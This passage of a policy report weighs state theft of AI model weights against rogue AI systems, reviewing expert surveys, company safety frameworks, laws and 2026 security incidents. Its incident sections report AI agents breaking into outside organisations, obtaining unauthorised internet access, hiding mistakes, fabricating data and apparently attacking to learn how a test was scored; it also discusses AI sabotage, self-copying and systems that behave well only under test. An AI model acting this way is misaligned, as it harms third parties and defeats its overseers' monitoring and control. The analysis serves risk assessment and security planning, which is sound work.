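The rest of the list also depends more on the figure for effort and existing work than on importance. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, while the figure for effort and existing work ranges from about 4 for the resource hub to about 2,000 for confidential computing. The hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness although it has the lowest importance score of the 20. A list like this is useful to a small organisation choosing its first project, but a government with billions to spend would be wrong to start at the top and work down.

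Work on AI systems divides the same way. Writing a risk framework or a threat model costs little and scores well, whereas permission frameworks and mathematical proofs score 0.03 each, below deterrence. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* states more generally that the most cost-effective projects give the field common tools, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

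The threat modelling project is also not as focused on rogue AI as its title suggests. Its original description is of a highly capable model that attacks its host autonomously, but "at the direction of an attacker". The fuller version in the agenda covers an AI system attacking by itself, a criminal group hijacking an agent, and an employee using one as cover. Eight people appear to have rated the project's importance, giving it two 5s, three 4s and three 3s. The simple average is just under 3.9, close to the 4.0 for deterrence, so the project's absence from the importance list is weak evidence that experts care less about AI systems as attackers.

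### Who gains from the agenda

Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model testing, security assessment and auditing to frontier AI companies and governments. Two of the three, Lahav and his co-founder Omer Nevo, own shares in the company. The disclosure statement lists recommendations that could enlarge Irregular's market, including specifications for red-teaming, auditing protocols, public-private partnerships and security standards. Another author, Everett Smith, is a founder of Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The projects closest to Watertight AI's business are the risk framework for agents, the permission frameworks and the mathematical proofs.

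Seven of the 18 projects on the two lists therefore match a business interest that the authors disclosed. The seven include work against both state attackers and misbehaving AI systems, so the conflict of interest does not clearly favour either kind of work. It could still favour projects that create demand for outside contractors over, say, a change that a company's own staff could make for nothing.

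Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The workshop participants gave the importance ratings, but the organisers chose whom to invite, wrote the first list of projects and decided which suggestions to merge.

RAND had the paper checked by independent reviewers who had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect and who received the full disclosure statement beforehand. RAND asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This review is a serious safeguard against overstated conclusions, but it could not change who had taken part in the research.

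### A survey of technical research

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research organisation, had tried a broader approach a year earlier. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied. They rated only the fields they knew, so most areas received only a handful of ratings, and the survey dropped 29 areas that had too few. Of the respondents who described their background, about half were academics, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government.

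Respondents gave each area two marks from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on securing model weights averaged 4.50 for importance, which put it joint eleventh of the 76 remaining areas, but only 3.25 for tractability. Its promise score was 14.63, which ranked 31st. Tests of how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks also averaged 4.50 for importance, but their tractability average of 4.25 gave them a promise score of 19.13, which ranked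 fifth.

One point of tractability thus separates fifth place from 31st. Only four people rated weight security, and if one of them had rated its tractability one point higher, it would have risen to 22nd.

| Research area | Main attacker | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | The AI system | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
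| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | The AI system | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | Thieves | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | Thieves | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Data centre security | Thieves and saboteurs | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 | 34 |
| Access control | Thieves | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | The AI system | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58 |

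Respondents rated access control, meaning strict limits on who and what can reach the weights, the most important of the seven, but it ranks second to last for promise. Monitoring agents scores well on both measures and received nine ratings, more than most areas. But not everything aimed at rogue AI did well. Respondents gave self-copying the same importance as control mechanisms for untrusted models, but ranked it 43 places lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

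That sum is small compared with the share of a company's budget that Jeffrey guessed SL5 would take. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list weight security, access control and confidential computing among the important areas that probably need larger programmes lasting several years. Their respondents' opinions on data centre security had the third-largest spread in the survey.

The survey left out policy, so it could not have ranked a national deterrence strategy. It also had no category for states, so a thief in the table could be an intelligence service, a criminal or a dishonest employee.

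### A ranking of harms

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about dangers instead of remedies. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study came out of MIT's work cataloguing AI risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis.

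For each of 24 risks, experts in the relevant area estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

The five most severe risks, if governments and companies carried on as they were, came out as follows.

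| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Attacks on AI systems are not on the list. MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines 24 risks and describes this one as the exploitation of weaknesses in AI systems, their software tools or their hardware, leading to unauthorised access, data breaches or manipulated behaviour. It is also not among the five risks that the experts most often chose when asked for their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities had 21.6%.

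The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe over a five-year period if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. They put it at 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and between 5% and 10% for attacks on AI systems.

Experts who gave this answer could still believe that securing AI is one of the best ways to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a state steals a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to design a pathogen. The theft belongs under attacks on AI systems, the pathogen under weapons, and the race that follows under competition. An expert who is asked how much harm each risk will do may well count the deaths under weapons, even though better security at the developer would have prevented them. The study's definitions also put an AI system that spreads copies of itself under dangerous capabilities or under AI pursuing its own goals,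 even though stopping it is part of AI security.

Saeri and colleagues argue that protecting model weights is one of the measures that could reduce many of the 24 risks at once, but the panel did not rate this claim.

Some answers suggest that the experts saw attacks on AI systems partly as a commercial problem. They considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to these attacks, as well as to fraud and system failures, while their strongest concerns for national security were dangerous capabilities and weapons. But the study cannot separate states from other attackers, because its category for weapons and cyberattacks includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a commercial tool.

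The percentages also need caution. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the 21% chance of catastrophe includes outcomes that kill far fewer than a million people. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were using a threshold of 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

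### Comparing the panels

All three groups put the behaviour and abilities of AI systems near the top. Workshop participants ranked permission frameworks for agents third for importance, IAPS respondents ranked the monitoring of agents fourth, and experts in the Delphi study gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe among the five leading risks. By Chaver's count, very few people work on rogue AI, so the work people do doesn't match what experts rate highly. This holds even though dangerous capabilities also include what human users can do with a model.

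Experts at the workshop and in the IAPS survey, the two studies that considered cost, agreed about theft more than their rankings suggest. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance at the workshop but had the lowest cost-effectiveness score that Gekker and colleagues published. In the survey, it ranked joint seventh for importance but 23rd for promise. Both groups thought protecting weights with special hardware mattered a great deal but would be slow and expensive. Based on these views, a donor with $10 million could reasonably pay for monitoring AI agents, and a government could reasonably pay for hardware.

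They disagree about the importance of testing what models can do. Six of the ten most promising areas in the IAPS survey involve such tests, including whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The closest project on the workshop's lists, an analysis of how hacking abilities could affect society, has an importance score of 13.18, among the lowest published. Chaver's priorities don't include measuring hacking skills either. The IAPS respondents answered at least a year before the agenda appeared, and some of the testing work they wanted may have been done by then. They were also mostly machine learning researchers, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether they had favoured their own subjects.

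The rankings differ most on deterring states. Workshop participants ranked it first. They could choose government policies, and Gekker and colleagues had invited people with experience in national security and cybersecurity. The IAPS survey offered only technical research, and the Delphi study separated the theft of a model from what the thief does with it, so neither let its experts name state theft as their main worry.

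The rankings also depend on how the studies recruited their experts. Gekker and colleagues relied heavily on professional networks, and about nine in ten of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited did not take part. With eight or nine ratings for a project, or four for a research area, one person can change the order within a top ten. A larger panel would reduce that problem, but not the bias from inviting people who already work on AI risk. Even in the Delphi study, as few as 34 experts rated some risks.

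Officials with access to classified evidence about foreign intelligence services might answer differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) comes from a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts about advanced AI. The IAPS panel included very few members of this group.

No panel compared a state attacker with a rogue AI system causing the same outcome. A study could do this by asking the same people how likely each is to cause a million deaths by 2030, and how much ten more security workers would lower each probability. Until then, an organisation can use a rank of first or 31st to help choose between projects, but not to work out how many people to move from one threat to the other.

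## Which attackers policies, standards and laws name

Frontier AI companies publish policies on the dangers they prepare for, and some governments now require them to. These documents show which attackers a company publicly says it is responsible for defending against, but not how many people work on the defence or whether it would succeed.

Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Eleven of the 12 policies include measures to protect model weights. Far fewer list the AI system itself as a source of danger:

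- Google DeepMind lists misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.
- Magic, which builds coding models, lists autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and keeps itself running.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, list loss of control.

Microsoft's category of "advanced autonomy" could count as a fifth case. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so it dealt with people who misuse a model. Naver addresses rogue AI but is the only company that promises no measures to protect model weights from theft.

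These labels are only a rough guide. Cohere protects its weights, but the risks it lists include malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but smaller in scale than a catastrophe. METR's entry for Anthropic mentions weapons, AI research and cyber operations, but not misalignment. Yet once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals.

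### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides the people who might steal such a model into those the company's security should stop and those it does not have to stop.

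ASL-3 security should stop:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorists
- corporate espionage teams
- employees who have no access to the systems that process model weights
- state-sponsored programmes that attack widely, without new techniques or a particular target.

It need not stop:

- state-sponsored programmes that single out Anthropic, by inventing new attacks or recruiting an insider
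- about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, which can exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about
- employees who have access to the systems that process weights, or who can request it.

State attackers appear on both the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers and the list of those it doesn't. Anthropic is supposed to withstand a phishing email that an intelligence service sends to thousands of companies, but ASL-3 doesn't cover an operation that the service plans against Anthropic in particular.

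The exclusion of employees is just as important, because those with access to the weights are best placed to take them. In Nevo's example, 50 employees have permission to read the weights, and all 50 would be out of scope. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 requires less protection against them than SL3 does, even though the two levels have the same number.

Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025. Until then it had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On its page of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision, and it gave two reasons in the policy's list of changes. For weapons, it said the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals on almost any request) was more likely to cause than theft. For models that could automate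 junior research work, it said the main danger was that the AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

The reasoning about weapons is plausible for amateurs, who can copy a jailbreak far more easily than they can run a stolen frontier model. It doesn't apply to a state that wants to catch up in AI development, the case that worried Zabel and Muehlhauser. Anthropic left out targeted state attacks because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. But a stolen model could save a country's AI companies a great deal of research even if it added nothing to the government's weapons programme.

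In its reasoning about sabotage, Anthropic used the danger of rogue AI to justify a narrower defence against people, but it did not add AI systems to the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It left AI systems to be addressed in the written case about misaligned goals.

### From a requirement to a recommendation

Version 2.2 did address state attackers. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against weight theft by "state-level adversaries". It also expected to need ASL-4 for models that gave substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The company promised to specify the safeguards before it trained or deployed any such model, but it had not yet written the ASL-4 standard.

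Under its old policy, Anthropic would delete a model's weights and pause the training of comparable or more capable models if it could not meet ASL-3 security by any interim measure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company reached the next capability level without the required safeguards.

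Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has put defence against states mostly among the recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division. For two kinds of model it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4:

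- models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to invent new chemical or biological weapons
- models that could automate AI research.

For models that automate research, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including groups backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 seems too low for that, because a model that could do the work of a research laboratory would surely attract the top-priority state operations for which RAND reserved SL5. Anthropic partly allows for this by tying the necessary level to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. It adds that companies and states inside such a regime need not treat each other as potential thieves. If a leading state stayed outside, RAND's definitions would suggest that SL5 is necessary.

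Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace. The argument has some force for theft, because a state that wants a frontier model needs to break into only one of the companies that have one. SL4 at Anthropic would achieve less if a rival kept a similar model behind SL2. The argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead, and Anthropic has kept a commitment for that case. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

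The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that almost no meaningful commitments on model releases remain, and objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument. However, when a report on a model that can automate research omits information needed to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see that information and publish an assessment. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the decision, and in some cases the board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve it. A reviewer who thought the defences against states were too weak could say so publicly but could not block the model's release.

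### Work on the strongest attackers

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) plans to maintain ASL-3 or better and to research ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers", but writes that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness because attackers keep adapting. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets it will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments.

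Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a research project on how staff would work under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the outside world. The company had planned to finish a list of the components it needed and a first analysis of costs by 15 May. It moved the deadline to 30 September to put the resources into a broad set of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and begun using some of the necessary controls, but it had given little attention to the accompanying physical security.

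When Anthropic had to choose, it put general hardening ahead of preparation for the strongest states, which is better evidence of its priorities than a policy statement. SL4 and SL5 require the ordinary measures too, but the order matters if the company is right that AI could automate research as soon as early 2027, because the broad improvements are targeted for July 2027.

In another project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had altered or replaced the model. While developing it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all the text its models produce internally. The signatures have revealed one harmless fault so far.

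In version 2.2, Anthropic also estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which would be 100 to 200 people at a company of 2,000. Version 3.4 has no such figure for outsiders to check against the company's hiring.

### AI systems as insiders

While Anthropic weakened its promises about state attackers, it paid more attention to AI systems as attackers. In version 3.4, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. It thinks such sabotage is most likely in the near term inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence staff use to judge their safety.

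The recommended defences resemble those against a disloyal employee. They include dividing up access, reviewing code, restricting what AI systems can do and monitoring them. Developers should also collect evidence about whether their models tend to deceive or sabotage people. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against human insiders with the greatest possible access, up to the chief executive. It left such well-placed insiders out of ASL-3.

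The company's plan includes a goal called "eyes on everything", due by 1 January 2027. The company would keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The people who build this system will be working against spies, dishonest colleagues and rogue deployments at once.

Anthropic points out a weakness in this plan in another part of the policy. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence. An AI that searches the records for sabotage could be one of the systems committing it, and a human team would then need another way to check.

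Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers weight security in its chapter on misalignment, alongside sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed computing environment. It therefore treats weight security as a defence against the model itself as well as against thieves.

Until version 3.4, Anthropic promised to share its complete risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited one to the rest, because some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. The change reduces the number of people who could leak that information, but also the number who could notice a mistake in it.

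### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) bases its requirements on what a model can do. OpenAI does not release a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. METR lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the three areas for these thresholds.

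OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires defences against different attackers depending on the risk area. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, for models released outside the company, safeguards against misuse. Only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. On that reading, a model that could help someone make a pathogen must be protected from thieves and malicious users, but the rating requires no defence against the model itself. The commentary also says that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

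That gap became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training, partly because of this evidence and partly because its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It was also preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

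OpenAI (2026) published a second document for regulators in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. These match the four risks that companies are supposed to assess under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI probably gave loss of control its own heading because of the code, since the three areas in the Preparedness Framework do not include it.

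Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets separate thresholds for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. It recommends RAND security levels for particular thresholds, up to SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, the company treats SL4 as a recommendation and does not promise to reach it alone. xAI set a lower goal in its 2025 policy, where it promised to protect its models from a motivated non-state attacker.

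### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. METR quotes the code's requirement that signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others they expect. The code counts a model that copies itself to outside systems or commits sabotage as an insider threat. It is therefore more explicit about rogue AI than about intelligence services, which a company must consider only if it expects them to attack.

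California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer keeps anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring the weights of unreleased models. It must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law sets no level of security and does not mention attacks on the weights by states. A company could therefore exclude targeted state attacks from its framework, as ASL-3 does, and still follow it.

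New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to describe their cybersecurity protections but doesn't set a security level, and it covers severe harm caused by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

Anthropic describes how it complies with SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as OpenAI does with its governance framework. This limits what the laws add, because a legal duty to follow a published framework does not automatically extend to more ambitious goals that a company publishes elsewhere.

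| Document | Date | Attackers named | Highest security level | AI treated as an attacker? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 2.2 | May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders without access to weights, untargeted state campaigns | ASL-3; ASL-4 against states promised for later models | Yes, but outside the security standard | Voluntary, since replaced |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4, own plan | July 2026 | Most attackers; insiders | ASL-3 or better | Yes | Voluntary |
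| Anthropic, policy 3.4, advice to industry | July 2026 | Everyone up to top-tier states; insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4 | Yes | Recommendation |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Starts from capabilities | No RAND level | Only through cyber capabilities | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.0 | September 2025 | Those in the RAND levels it recommends | SL4 for automated AI research | Yes, as misalignment | Voluntary |
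| Meta's policy | 2025 | People seeking to misuse models, from small unskilled cells to groups with extensive resources | No RAND level | No | Voluntary |
| xAI's policy | 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | No RAND level | Yes, as loss of control | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the company expects | Set by the company | Yes, as an insider | Voluntary, under a binding law |
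| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Anyone inside or outside the company | None | Yes | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No list | None | Yes | Binding |

### RAND's scale in policy

RAND published its security levels in 2024, between the first version of Anthropic's policy in September 2023 and the second in October 2024. In the second version, Anthropic clarified which attackers ASL-3 covered. By version 2.2, Anthropic listed RAND's report among the guidance it would follow where appropriate, and in its current policy it recommends SL4 by name.

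RAND's scale suits these documents because most of them set capability thresholds at which a company must apply certain safeguards, and RAND had already arranged security measures in ascending order. A company can also use a level such as "SL4" to tell policymakers which attackers its defences should stop, without revealing the exact defences to people trying to get past them.

But because the scale has no class for AI systems, a company cannot use it to rate its defences against its own models. Accordingly, Anthropic recommends a level for theft, but for sabotage by AI systems it lists likely measures and asks for a strong argument. A board can ask its security chief how far the company is from SL4 and how many people it would take to get there. There is no equally simple question about rogue deployments, which may make it harder to get staff to work on them.

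The levels also depend on what attackers could do in 2024. If AI tools let the ten criminals in RAND's SL3 operation do the work of 100 specialists, they could get past unchanged SL3 defences that were designed to stop them.

There are many policies, but much less public evidence of the security that companies have achieved. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says the world's risk management frameworks are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

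Bengio and colleagues also describe a problem for any policy that requires stronger security only once a model reaches a capability threshold. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a company may miss a dangerous capability before release. It would then not know that its own policy called for stronger security, and the weights would be protected only by defences meant for a less dangerous model.

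## Recorded incidents and the staff moved in response

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated how good its models were at hacking. Other break-ins became public the same year. In some, people attacked a frontier AI company, and in others a company's own AI systems attacked someone else.

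### Attacks by people

| Case | Target | What the attacker obtained | Who disclosed it | State link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, 2023 | OpenAI | Details about GPT-4 from internal messages | People familiar with the matter, through the press | None established |
| Theft by an employee, arrested March 2024 | Google | Thousands of pages about its AI technology | US prosecutors | Proven: for China |
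| Hidden recorder, October 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Unknown | OpenAI and the US Justice Department | Alleged contact with a Saudi royal |
| Hacktron intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI | Access to employees' ChatGPT accounts and the main code repository | Hacktron | None |
| Cathedral intrusion, reported October 2026 | Anthropic | Meeting transcripts, salary data, staff messages, some customer contacts | Cathedral | None |

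Only the Google case has a proven link to a state. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former employee of stealing confidential information on behalf of China, according to a November 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express. He was an insider, and he took the kind of know-how that RAND considers hard to guard.

The Saudi link in the recorder case is so far an allegation. Prosecutors say that an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture, and he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Straits Times reported that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications, which is not a charge of spying for a government.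 Even if the filing is accurate, the recordings could have been meant for the royal's business rather than the Saudi state.

Reuters describes the 2023 attacker only as an outsider. OpenAI said this person accessed only channels that the whole company could read on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Two security companies, Hacktron and Cathedral, used AI to break into AI companies and demonstrate weaknesses. Three Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Cathedral's staff tried for a few days to break into Anthropic and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

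Anthropic disputes how much the Cathedral case matters. It said it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a Washington Post report. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI start-up Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious.

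A senior US official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might soon be able to as well. The worry is reasonable, though nobody has found signs that anyone else used the same flaws. Cathedral also benefits from alarm about such attacks, since three federal agencies recently hired it for cybersecurity work.

SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals, a much larger force than three researchers with a commercial AI model. However, OpenAI says its main repository does not contain model weights, and Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach its weights or source code. The two intrusions therefore exposed weak protection for internal information but did not test the defences around the weights.

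### Attacks by AI systems

| Case | Target | What the AI systems obtained | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face | A limited set of data and several accounts | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Three outside organisations | Unauthorised access | Anthropic |
| Government websites, summer 2026 | US government agencies | Unclear; agents probed the sites | OpenAI |
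| Internet access, September 2026 | OpenAI's own restrictions | A connection to the internet | OpenAI |

These were all rogue deployments. None has a reported link to a state, and none caused harm anywhere near the scale of a catastrophe.

Hugging Face reported the July attack first. Several days later, OpenAI said that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were responsible, according to *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian news magazine Profile. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

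OpenAI has had the most known cases of this kind. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) counts about a dozen incidents in which the company's systems did things nobody had told them to do. They hacked or tried to breach organisations, moved files onto the open internet, hid mistakes and made up data. Making up data is much less serious than breaking into a company, so the total depends heavily on what one counts as an incident.

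Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google and Meta have also revealed that AI systems left their testing environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

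Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the research non-profit AI Futures Project, blames OpenAI's poor security and careless training for its models' behaviour. He says other companies are not much better. OpenAI's high total could also come partly from outside scrutiny and internal searches that followed the Hugging Face attack.

### Why case counts cannot rank the threats

More of the incidents on record in 2026 involve AI systems than proven state attackers, but this doesn't show that AI systems are the greater threat. A theft by a state enters the public record only if the victim notices it, someone works out who was behind it, and someone discloses it. A skilled intelligence service tries to avoid being noticed or identified.

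In his 2024 talk, Jeffrey said that most attacks by states are never detected. He based this on leaked NSA records. Most of the targets they listed had never appeared in any public account of an attack. Being listed does not prove that the agency got in, some victims may have noticed an intrusion and kept quiet, and the records cover only one country's operations. But if the agency did get into most of these targets, the public record of state theft would be badly incomplete, whether or not the victims noticed.

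Jeffrey went further and said he expected that states had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies. This is an informed guess, since he offered no known case, but he gave examples from other fields. Chinese state hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, partly by getting into less secure suppliers, and 22 million US government personnel records, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect both.

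AI incidents are easier to find than state attacks because the AI system usually runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can keep logs and search them later. The developer can't search a foreign intelligence service's logs. In September 2026, OpenAI searched its own logs and found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time.

That review also showed that the count of AI incidents is incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, the victim reported the attack before OpenAI said that its agents had carried it out. Like a good spy, an AI system that recognised a test, behaved well during it and hid what it did elsewhere would be missing from the record.

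Outside testers are poorly placed to find such a system. Some get days to study a model where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share a single connection with a limit on its use. They also depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said this obliges them to stay on good terms with the companies they are testing.

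Counts of known incidents can't support ranking state thefts above AI attacks, or the reverse, because nobody knows what share of each becomes public. Suppose, for illustration, that the public learns of one in 20 thefts by states and one in two attacks by AI systems. One known theft and ten known AI attacks would then represent 20 real cases of each. If the public learned of only one in 50 thefts, the one known theft would represent 50.

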